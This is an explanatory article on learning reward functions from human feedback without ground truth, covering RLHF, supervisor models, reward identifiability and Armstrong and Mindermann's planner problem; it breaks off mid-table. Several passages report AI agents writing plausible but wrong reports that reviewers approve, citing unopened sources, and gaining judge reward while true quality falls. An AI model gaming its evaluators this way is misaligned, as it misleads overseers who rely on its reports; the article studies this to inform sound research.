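# Value learning without ground truth: fitting reward functions when no reliable labels exist

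## The problem of learning values without checkable labels

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, comparisons and judgments, so programmers don't have to specify the goal by hand. The inferred goal is usually a reward function, which scores each step of the system's behaviour, with higher scores for better steps. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that human values are too complex to program explicitly, so the best hope may be a machine that learns them. Daniel Dewey proposed a formal version in 2011, according to the entry *Value Learning* on the online forum LessWrong. He suggested giving an agent a pool of candidate utility functions with a probability for each, and having it act on the weighted average as evidence comes in.

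The evidence about the values to be learned comes from a supervisor, the person, group or system whose behaviour or judgments serve as a guide to them. In much of machine learning, somebody could check such evidence against ground truth, the correct answer. For example, somebody can look at a photograph labelled "bus" and see whether it shows one. For much of what people want from capable AI systems, nobody can do this check.

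Suppose an analyst at a pension fund asks an AI research agent whether a new kind of battery will become cheap enough to matter within ten years. The agent returns a thirty-page report with ninety citations. The analyst reads it over an afternoon, spot-checks four references, finds the work thorough and approves it. One of the cost figures behind the conclusion comes from a source that measured something else, but she could only have discovered this by redoing the research. Her approval becomes a training label, and the next version of the agent learns to write more reports like this one.

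Some evidence suggests that her mistake is common. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated the answers of large language models (LLMs) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. An experimenter can measure how often supervisors miss errors only by planting the errors or holding the answer key. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The labels that would have gone into a dataset therefore hardly changed.

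*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) had AI systems work in simulated copies of real laboratories and checked 126 of the runs against a truth hidden from the systems. Forty-three runs produced correct reports. Of the other 83, 69 ended in a plausible report that got a main question wrong or left it open, and only 14 ended in an incomplete report or none at all. The sample overweights failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail overall.

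### States, returns and regret

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. It fits the battery report without strain. A state is the situation the agent is in: the question, the pages it has read, the draft so far. An action is its next move, such as a search, a click on a source or another paragraph. A policy is the rule that says what the agent does in each state, and a trajectory is one complete run, from the question to the finished report. The return G of a trajectory adds up its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

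G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Regret is the value lost by following a policy instead of the best one under the true reward function. It can grow undetected, as in this invented example. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every source the agent opens, since reading takes time and money, and +20 at the end for a sound conclusion, with no discounting. A careful policy opens twelve sources and gets the answer right, for a return of 8. A hasty policy opens four and gets it wrong, for a return of −4. The analyst approves both reports, so both receive the +20 in the training data, and the recorded returns are 8 for the careful policy and 16 for the hasty one. Training therefore selects the hasty policy, which doubles the recorded return but has a regret of 12 if the careful policy was the best available. Nobody can compute that regret without the true reward function, which the labels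 were supposed to supply.

### From behaviour or comparisons to a reward function

One of the two standard ways of getting a reward function from people is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. A system might watch the analyst write reports, notice that she opens every source for a cost figure but few of the sources for historical background, and infer that accuracy about costs matters more to her. That inference could be wrong, since she may just have been short of time that week. Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties: demonstrations do not in general determine the rewards behind them, somebody has to be able to demonstrate the task well, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people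 often do not act as they would want a machine to act.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from judgments instead, most often comparisons. In its basic form, the agent produces trajectories and the supervisor says which of two trajectories, or two segments, is better. A program fits a reward function to the accumulated answers, the agent trains against that function, and the loop repeats with trajectories from the improved agent. This is easier for people because the analyst only has to recognise a good battery report, not write one. That is a real advantage when the output is a backflip or a dinner recommendation, but a much smaller one when it is a thirty-page report on electrochemistry.

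To turn comparisons into numbers, RLHF needs a rule that connects what the supervisor values with what the supervisor picks. The usual rule treats people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For two trajectories A and B the probabilities have to add up to one, so the chance of picking A is exp(βG(A)) divided by exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(βG(A)) gives the comparison model, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

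P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

The parameter β measures how reliably the supervisor's choices follow the difference in value. At β = 0 both options are equally likely to be chosen, and when β is large the supervisor nearly always chooses the better one. Solving the formula for the difference in return gives ln(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the rate at which supervisors prefer one option to the other. If supervisors prefer report A to report B 73% of the time and β is 1, the difference is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. With the same β, a rate of 50% would imply no difference, and 90% a difference of about 2.2. In practice, a program fits all the comparisons at once by searching for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

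### Why every inference needs a supervisor model

The figure of 1 depends on β, which can't be determined from the 73% alone. If supervisors are twice as reliable, with β = 2, the same votes imply a difference of only about 0.5. Bias can also change which report the votes imply is better. Suppose that β is 1, A is the longer report, and these supervisors overrate longer reports by one unit of return, regardless of quality. Then the 73% is what we would see if the two reports were equally good. If they overrate longer reports by two units, the same 73% means that B is better by 1.

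By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function R given the data is proportional to P(data | R) × P(R). A reward function ranks reports but doesn't assign probabilities to clicks, so P(data | R) is undefined until someone adds an assumption about how people who hold those values produce clicks. That assumption is the supervisor model. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry formula this way, as a model of how the labeller generates answers. When the supervisor model differs from the way the supervisor really produces feedback, it is misspecified, and the difference ends up in the fitted reward function as if it were part of what the supervisor values.

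In *What is ambitious value learning?* and the discussion beneath it, Shah (2018) applies the same test to more philosophical proposals by asking what "mistake model" each contains. One commenter suggests that an AI should first learn how people want their lives to go, let them work out their values under those conditions, and only then learn from them. Shah replies that this plan also has a mistake model, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thinks this model is better than most but may still be false. Formal results limit what can be inferred even from a supervisor who makes no mistakes, and unknown biases make inference harder still, but the need for some model of the supervisor is more basic than either problem.

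### Predicting a supervisor and learning their values

Developers usually test a fitted reward function on comparisons held out from fitting, and count how often it picks the same winner as the supervisor. The test helps catch a reward function that has merely memorised its data, but it doesn't measure whether the function is correct about value. In the earlier example of two equally good reports, suppose the supervisors give a one-unit bonus for length. A reward function that has learned the bonus picks the longer report every time and agrees with 73% of the held-out votes. The true reward function scores the reports equally, so the tie is broken at random and it agrees with only 50%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore favour the one with the length bias.

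The most relevant benchmark for the analyst's case is *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models as judges of AI-written research reports. No gold standard exists for such reports, so the researchers built a substitute. Two language models scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and the researchers kept groups of reports of similar length whose scores were consistent and not too far apart. Human checkers who held or were studying for PhDs then removed the cases where their own view diverged completely from the scores. On the remaining 160 pairs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the label 91.9% of the time and Kimi-K2 87.5%. The best of the conventional reward models, which output a single score, reached 68.1%, and one reward model reached only 38.8%, well below chance.

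These numbers compare judges with one another, and they suggest that a reward model that rates chat well may rate research poorly. But "accuracy" here means agreement with rubric scores that human readers did not reject outright. If the rubric, the scoring model and the human checker all missed a mistake, the benchmark would still treat the resulting label as correct, and a judge that spotted the mistake would lose a point. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that language-model training tolerates erroneous rewards, also acknowledges that agreement with its "golden" verifier does not establish ground-truth correctness.

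An evaluator can also agree with human labels fairly often without examining the cases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on whether an AI agent had complied with policy. Their weighted agreement with the humans was between 0.595 and 0.672, while a rule that labeled every case "compliant" scored 0.688.

Predicting the supervisor is enough for some purposes. If the aim is an assistant that writes reports about as well as the analyst does, it can copy her errors along with her skills and leave nobody worse off than before. Shah argues that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas learning what people care about is supposed to let a system exceed it. To surpass the analyst, a system has to separate what she values from the mistakes she makes, but two reward functions can predict every click equally well and still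 disagree about which clicks were mistakes.

### Random error, systematic error and missing information

Different kinds of label error need different remedies. Some errors are random, as when a tired rater makes a choice they would not make on another day. The comparison model describes this noise with the parameter β, and the errors average out with more data. If five independent raters each pick the better report 73% of the time, their majority picks it about 87% of the time.

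Systematic errors lean in one direction, so collecting more labels makes an estimate more precise without correcting its bias. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, an LLM judge assessed whether agents had completed their tasks. It passed 39.9% of the episodes that the human labellers had failed, but failed only 1.8% of those they had passed. Asking such a judge five times, or asking five judges with the same leaning, would mostly repeat the same wrong passes.

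A supervisor who reasons perfectly can still make mistakes if she lacks information. Suppose an agent cites a source it never opened, and the supervisor sees only the finished text. She may weigh every sentence correctly and still approve it. Similarly, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a reward model given only the generated text cannot distinguish a valid step from a fabricated but plausible one. Adding more readers or training them better will not help if they see only the same text, but a log of what the agent opened might.

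Only random error is easy to recognise from the dataset alone, because it makes raters disagree. A shared bias or blind spot makes them agree, as we would also expect if they were all correct.

### Hidden and undetermined targets

In the cases so far, the supervisor got a fact wrong, such as whether the source measured battery costs. The analyst wants sound conclusions, so she would withdraw her approval if she saw the mismatch. Such a target is hidden, meaning that a value exists but the supervisor cannot reliably report it. Petersen discusses a pure example from Nick Bostrom, who imagines an AI with the goal of realising whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. The AI may be very unsure what the envelope contains and may revise its guesses as it learns about Bostrom, but the description inside stays the same. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about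 the goal".

Other targets are undetermined, meaning that no single fact settles what the supervisor or the group values. In the discussion of Shah's post, Shah and a commenter largely agree on one such case. A person who hears convincing moral argument A but never hears B may end up with different considered goals than if they had heard B but not A, and neither outcome need be a mistake. The commenter's example is the order in which he might have come across the writers Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

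The same report can raise both kinds of question. Whether its cost figure is right is hidden. How heavily it should weigh cheaper electricity against damage to a mining region may be undetermined, if the analyst has no settled view and would side with whichever consideration she read about first. Suppose 73% of a group of such analysts read about electricity first and vote for it. The comparison model with β = 1 again returns a difference of about 1 in favour of cheap electricity. The arithmetic is correct, but the result measures the order in which the analysts read the two considerations.

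Better instruments can help find a hidden target, at least in principle. An expert could trace the source, or everybody could wait ten years and look at battery prices. If the target is undetermined, somebody has to decide which procedure counts, such as taking the first reaction, the view after hearing both sides, or a vote. That decision is a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value or error, and observation alone cannot establish it. Some philosophers doubt that people have a fixed target of any kind, but the distinction matters even to those who think people mostly do, because collecting more labels can help with some hidden targets but cannot settle an undetermined one.

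### How much current training rests on such judgments

Some language-model training avoids the problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which a program can check the answer to every prompt. The model's developers chose this partly to avoid a learned reward model whose noise might dominate training. Mathematics and code are well suited to this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass its tests and still be very hard to maintain.

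Other developers use program checks where they can and judgments elsewhere. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports keeping verifiable and non-verifiable rewards separate in training. For the non-verifiable tasks, a second model compared each response with a fixed reference, and the training code converted that model's confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. This is the comparison model described above, with an AI in place of the analyst. A sampling round on human-preference tasks used 512 prompts with 8 responses each, as many responses as a round on reasoning tasks. An LLM judge scored research reports using a rubric. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes relying even less on human labels. For hard-to-verify tasks, its developers dropped the conventional reward model and had the network under training judge its own responses, guided by rubrics and a "minimal set" of human annotations. The developers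 claim that this makes the scoring robust.

A rubric breaks one judgment into several smaller ones, which helps only if the judge can make them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calculates the reward by adding the weights of the criteria that a response meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for the battery report might give +3 for answering the question, +2 for citing a source for every cost figure, and −5 for resting its conclusion on a misread source. If the report does all three, a judge who spots the misreading awards (3 + 2 − 5) / 5 = 0, while a judge who misses it awards the maximum of 1.

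It is hard to say how much of all training works like this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document the practice only in part. People can sometimes judge an answer even when no mechanical check exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones. It describes many fuzzy tasks, including writing, as easy to supervise. Its concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and it puts much of research in that class, including research on AI safety.

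They argue that training on those tasks makes the labels a worse guide. An agent that learns from approval stops making the errors that reviewers catch but keeps making the ones they miss, so a growing share of its remaining errors get approved. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar effect in controlled experiments with AI judges. Models trained against an ordinary LLM judge earned higher and higher rewards from it, while their scores from a separate judge, which the researchers had designated as the gold standard, began to fall. The researchers could see this because they had a second judge that they trusted more, whereas the analyst with her battery report has only her own approval to go by.

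## What perfect feedback can and cannot determine

Suppose the analyst never tires or misreads a source, sees everything the agent does and gives unlimited feedback. Suppose also that the supervisor model describes exactly how her values produce that feedback. Many different reward functions would still fit the feedback equally well. Biases and missing observations add to this ambiguity.

### Why behaviour fits many reward functions

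Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward. To see why, suppose that reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the return a supervisor can expect from state s if she keeps following her policy π. Her policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to a more valuable next state:

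E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a] for every state s and action a

If every state has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, every state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Both sides of the inequality then equal 10 whatever she does. Careful research and random clicking are therefore both optimal, so no amount of watching her could rule this reward function out.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This avoids the constant reward, but the choice among the remaining functions comes from the rule, not the evidence. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a rule of this kind with a range of settings on 100 random layouts of a simulated 10-by-10 grid. In each layout, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and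 the rest had none. Even for the best combination of layout and setting, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5.

Amin and Singh call some of the ambiguity representational, because no experiment could remove it. If rewards are assigned to states, multiplying them all by a positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states describe the same incentives as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They also put the constant reward in this class, since it fits the results of any experiment.

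The rest is experimental ambiguity, which a better experiment could reduce. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of those paths, has a smaller one. Moving the walls can distinguish these cases. In one layout the agent's route shows that y has a reward, and in another the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

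### Grouping reward functions by the data they produce

A system may not need to know which of the remaining functions is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when it can do without. Let f(R) be the data that a supervisor with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the learned function, such as an optimal policy. The data source puts two reward functions in the same group if they produce the same data. The intended use tolerates this ambiguity if every function in a group gives the same result:

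If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose the analyst values report A at 2 and report B at 1, and a second reward function gives them 4 and 2. If she only states which report she prefers, her answer fits both functions. Either function is enough to choose between the reports, since both rank A higher. But whether A is worth giving up 3 units of reward depends on which function is used, because A is worth 2 under the first and 4 under the second.

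If two reward functions produce the same data, no way of processing that data can tell them apart, because anything computed from it is the same for both. To separate them, a system needs a different source of data or an additional assumption.

### Potential shaping

One large family of changes to the reward function leaves the optimal policies alone in every environment. Skalse and colleagues credit the result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved it in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states that end the run, and define a new reward function:

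R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now receives extra reward for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over the first two steps, the added terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels. The same cancellation happens at each later step, so after n steps the new return is G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a long run γⁿ shrinks to zero, and in a run that ends the final potential is zero. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀), so every trajectory from the same starting state loses the same amount.

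The argument also holds from any intermediate state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number for every action available in s, so the best action and the differences between the actions' values stay the same. A Boltzmann-rational supervisor's choices depend only on those differences, so she would make the same mistakes at the same rates.

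In the earlier example without discounting, the careful policy had a true return of 8 and the hasty one −4. If the state "first draft finished" has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agent gains 5 when it finishes the draft and loses 5 on the next step, so the returns are still 8 and −4. Someone who read the shaped reward function might conclude that the analyst values first drafts highly, and her demonstrations could not show whether that is true.

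### Moving reward between outcomes

Skalse and colleagues identify another change that demonstrations cannot reveal, which they call S′-redistribution. It moves reward between an action's possible successor states without changing the action's average reward.

Suppose the agent can request a paper from an archive, which returns the published version or a preprint with equal probability. The analyst is equally happy with either, so the true reward is 1 for each. A learned reward function that gives 2 for the published version and 0 for the preprint has the same average. If the version doesn't affect later steps, a demonstrator with either reward function would request papers equally often.

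The archive then changes so that 90% of requests return the preprint. A request is still worth 1 under the true rewards, but under the learned rewards it is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2. Suppose the agent could instead use an abstract worth 0.5. It should request the paper, but an agent trained on the learned rewards would use the abstract, for a regret of 0.5 each time.

The error can be much larger. Rewards of (8.5, −6.5) also average 1 in the old archive, but they average −5 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the probabilities of the outcomes change, one can choose any average reward for the action in the new setting and find a reward function that produces it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. This depends on letting reward vary with the outcome. If the reward for requesting a paper had to be a single number, its average would be the same in both archives.

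Asking about the outcomes directly removes this ambiguity. With β = 1, an analyst whose true rewards are (1, 1) would choose the published version over the preprint half the time, while one with rewards of (2, 0) would choose it 88% of the time.

### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

The table gives results that Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data from one known environment, with β also known where it applies. An impossible transition is a step that can't happen in that environment, and an unreachable one is a step that no run from a starting state can include.

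| Feedback | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy, including all ties | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states | Yes |
| Choice probabilities between trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
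| Choice probabilities between whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| A bare ordering of trajectory fragments | At least the scale of the rewards, sometimes much more, and rewards of impossible transitions | Not always |

An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. If the analyst always opens the original source, we can't tell whether skipping it would be slightly worse or disastrous. A Boltzmann-rational analyst sometimes skips it, and how often she does so indicates how much worse skipping is, just as vote shares did for pairs of reports.

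Comparisons of fragments determine the most because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. These comparisons fix the reward of each possible step separately. Datasets for language models seldom contain them, since raters usually compare whole answers to the same question. Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its starting state, which cancels when both answers start from the same question. The reward can therefore include a different arbitrary constant for each question.

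*ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, notes the same limit for the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons determine the values of a fixed set of items only up to a constant, and only if the comparisons connect all the items. Suppose raters compare battery reports only with battery reports and mining reports only with mining reports. Adding 100 to every battery score changes none of the predicted choices. This wouldn't affect an agent told to write a battery report, but an agent that used the scores to choose a topic would always choose batteries.

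A supervisor who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who doesn't. For example, three outcomes might have rewards of 3, 2 and 0 under one reward function and 10, 2 and 0 under another. An error-free supervisor ranks them the same way under both functions. A Boltzmann-rational supervisor with β = 1 would choose the top outcome over the middle one 73% of the time under the first function and more than 99.9% of the time under the second. The difference between the functions matters if the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the top or bottom one. The gamble is worth 1.5 under the first function and 5 under the second, so it is better than the middle outcome only under the second.

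Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage of noisy choices depends on the exact form of Boltzmann noise and would not hold for many other kinds of error. For example, if the analyst's only mistake were clicking the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the stakes, she would choose the top outcome 95% of the time under both functions. Asking her to choose between gambles is a safer way to learn how much she prefers one outcome to another. If her preferences over probability distributions of whole trajectories are consistent, they determine the reward function up to scale, the same restricted form of shaping, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

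### Observing a supervisor in several environments

The analyst who opened few sources for historical background might have been uninterested in history or short of time. Observing her during a week without a deadline would help to tell which. Changing the archive can similarly help to separate the rewards she assigns to the two versions of a paper. Let x be the unknown reward for the published version and y the reward for the preprint. Suppose her choices between requesting a paper and an alternative worth 0 reveal the average reward of a request. The old archive returns each version half the time, which gives 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. The new one returns the preprint 90% of the time, which gives 0.1x + 0.9y = 1. The only solution to both equations is x = y = 1.

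The environments have to differ enough that a small error in an estimate doesn't greatly change the solution. If the second average is estimated slightly wrong, at 1.01, the 90% archive gives x = 0.9875 and y = 1.0125, which is nearly right. If the new archive returned the preprint only 51% of the time, the same error would give x = 0.5 and y = 1.5. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses principal angles to measure how much environments differ. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The larger the second of these angles, the better a reward function learned from two experts transfers to a new environment.

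Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed longer sequences of decisions, with rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the outcome. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying her actions. For any choice of a value v(s) for each state, the following reward function fits her policy π:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a]

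With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one number per state undetermined.

The last two terms resemble harmless potential shaping, but they contain an average over the outcomes of the old environment. Suppose the published version has a potential of 2 and the preprint a potential of 0, with no discounting. Shaping by outcome adds 2 when the published version arrives and subtracts 2 on the next step. If the reward can depend only on the action, each request instead gets a bonus of 1, the average in the old archive. In the new archive the agent still gains 1 per request but then loses only 0.2 on average, so the reward overvalues each request by 0.8. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate,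 2024) also allows reward to depend on the outcome, and argues that this reveals structure the narrower definition hides.

Under their narrower definition, Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough. If two demonstrators share a reward function but their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in a sufficiently informative way, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that is easier to check. It uses a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of independent columns in this matrix (its rank) is one less than twice the number of states. The matrix doesn't include the policies, so a researcher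 who knows the environments can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

Two environments are not always enough if reward depends on the outcome. When a request has three possible results, two averages give two equations for three unknown rewards, so more than one set of rewards fits both. Rolland and colleagues also prove that in some cases no number of experts is enough. Their example is an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past. If the price of lithium is such a variable, nothing the analyst does affects it. A reward for high prices then adds the same expected amount to every policy, so we cannot tell from her behaviour whether she wants the price high or low. This ambiguity does no harm unless someone gives the reward function to an agent that can move the market.

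An experimenter with complete control over the environment can do much better. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for rewards that depend only on the state. It finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between those two. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the experimenter can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control in practice.

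Experimenters usually have a limited set of environments, and some are much more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two small grids that have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in one grid produces a reward function that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

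*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which environments to request demonstrations in. The program first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function. It then requests demonstrations where they should add the most information about the parts that are still uncertain and matter for transfer. In the paper's experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward function with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The paper's guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the degree of randomness in the expert's choices is known. If the expert departs from that model, the guarantees hold only with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

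### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Whether ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate point out that ambiguity matters little if a system only imitates the demonstrator. If an agent will act on the reward function, designers can test for harm by taking several functions that fit the data equally well and comparing the policies they produce where the agent will work. The bonus for finishing a first draft passes this test, but the bonus for published papers fails it once the archive changes.

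Ambiguity can matter even in the original environment, because training may not find an optimal policy. Suppose optimal demonstrations show that a sound report is better than either an incomplete report or one with invented figures. One reward function that fits the demonstrations scores the three reports 20, 0 and −50, and another scores them 20, −50 and 0. Under either function, an agent will write a sound report if it can. If it can't, it will submit an incomplete report under the first function and invent figures under the second. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the best ones.

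A more basic problem is that even unlimited comparisons of fragments cannot determine the rewards of transitions that were impossible during training. Suppose the battery agent could only read and write during training, but its developers later let it send email. One reward function might give −10 for emailing an author without permission and another +10, though both match every judgment the analyst gave. Which one the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some functions over others that fit equally well.

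## Supervisors whose rationality is unknown

The ambiguity described so far remains even when the learning system knows exactly how the supervisor's values produce her behaviour. Usually nobody knows this. Suppose a man tells his friends that he wants to lose weight, and every evening he eats a slice of chocolate cake. A household AI has watched him for a year and is about to take over the shopping. It can predict the cake with near certainty, but it still has to decide whether to buy one. Several accounts of the man fit what it has seen:

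| What he values | How he fails | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health more than cake | In the evening he gives too much weight to a pleasure close at hand | Keep cake out of the house |
| Cake more than health | He doesn't; he talks about dieting to be polite | Buy the cake |
| Health more than cake | He thinks a slice has 90 calories | Show him the label |
| Anything at all | He eats from habit and would do so whatever he valued | Find some other evidence |

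What he tells his friends doesn't show which account is right, because talking is also behaviour. Each account can explain what he says, whether as a sincere wish, good manners or another habit.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. It plays the role of the supervisor model, except that the system now has to infer it along with the values. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

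p(R) = π.

They assume that the system already has the man's whole policy and a full description of the environment, in order to separate this problem from the ordinary difficulty of learning from limited data. The system can predict what the man would do in every situation, so watching him for another year would add no information.

Even then, the policy rules out no reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, we can define a planner p_π that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p_π(R) = π, so the pair (p_π, R) is compatible with the policy. The policy also rules out few planners, because it excludes only those that don't produce π for any reward function.

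The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say themselves, because it allows any planner whatever. But Bayes' rule, which needed a supervisor model before, now needs a prior P(p) over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Observation may never correct that prior. If the system starts with equal probabilities for "weak-willed dieter" and "contented cake-eater", and both hypotheses predict that the person will eat cake every evening, the probabilities will still be equal after a thousand evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

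Changing the environment may not help here, although it could remove much of the earlier ambiguity. If the man moves to a town with no bakery and stops eating cake, he may have escaped a temptation, or he may love cake but not enough to drive an hour for it. A planner can fail differently in every environment, so whatever values we assume he has, some planner will fit the new behaviour.

### How much an unknown planner can cost

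Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a bound in 2017 for agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners. Write V(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under R and V*(R) for the highest possible, so that the regret of π is V*(R) − V(π, R). If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then for every policy π,

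max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

In words, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

A short proof uses the fact that if a reward function R is possible, so is −R. Let M be the largest regret that any policy can have, and suppose policy π′ has regret M under the reward function R′. Take any other policy π. Its regret under R′ is V*(R′) − V(π, R′). Under −R′ all returns change sign, so π does worse than π′ by V(π, R′) − V(π′, R′), and its regret is at least that much. The two regrets sum to at least V*(R′) − V(π′, R′), which is M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

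Suppose that, for the household AI, either cake is worth 1 and fruit −1, or the reverse. Over two evenings, buying the wrong food both times has a regret of 4. Buying each food once has a regret of 2 in either case, and no plan has a lower maximum regret.

The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. It also depends on having ruled nothing out. Establishing just the sign of the man's reward function would exclude −R′, and the proof above would no longer hold.

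### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, seldom cause problems for machine learning in practice, because learning systems favour simple hypotheses. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a line, for example, but a system that favours simplicity will choose the line. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not similarly favour "he likes cake but wants to be healthy" over stranger accounts of the man.

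The argument begins with three degenerate planner-reward pairs, which fit any policy without explaining it. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 for any other action. For any planner p, the reversed planner −p acts as p would if the reward function were negated, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

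| Pair | Reward for eating the cake | Reward for declining | Why he eats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | He has no values and always acts this way |
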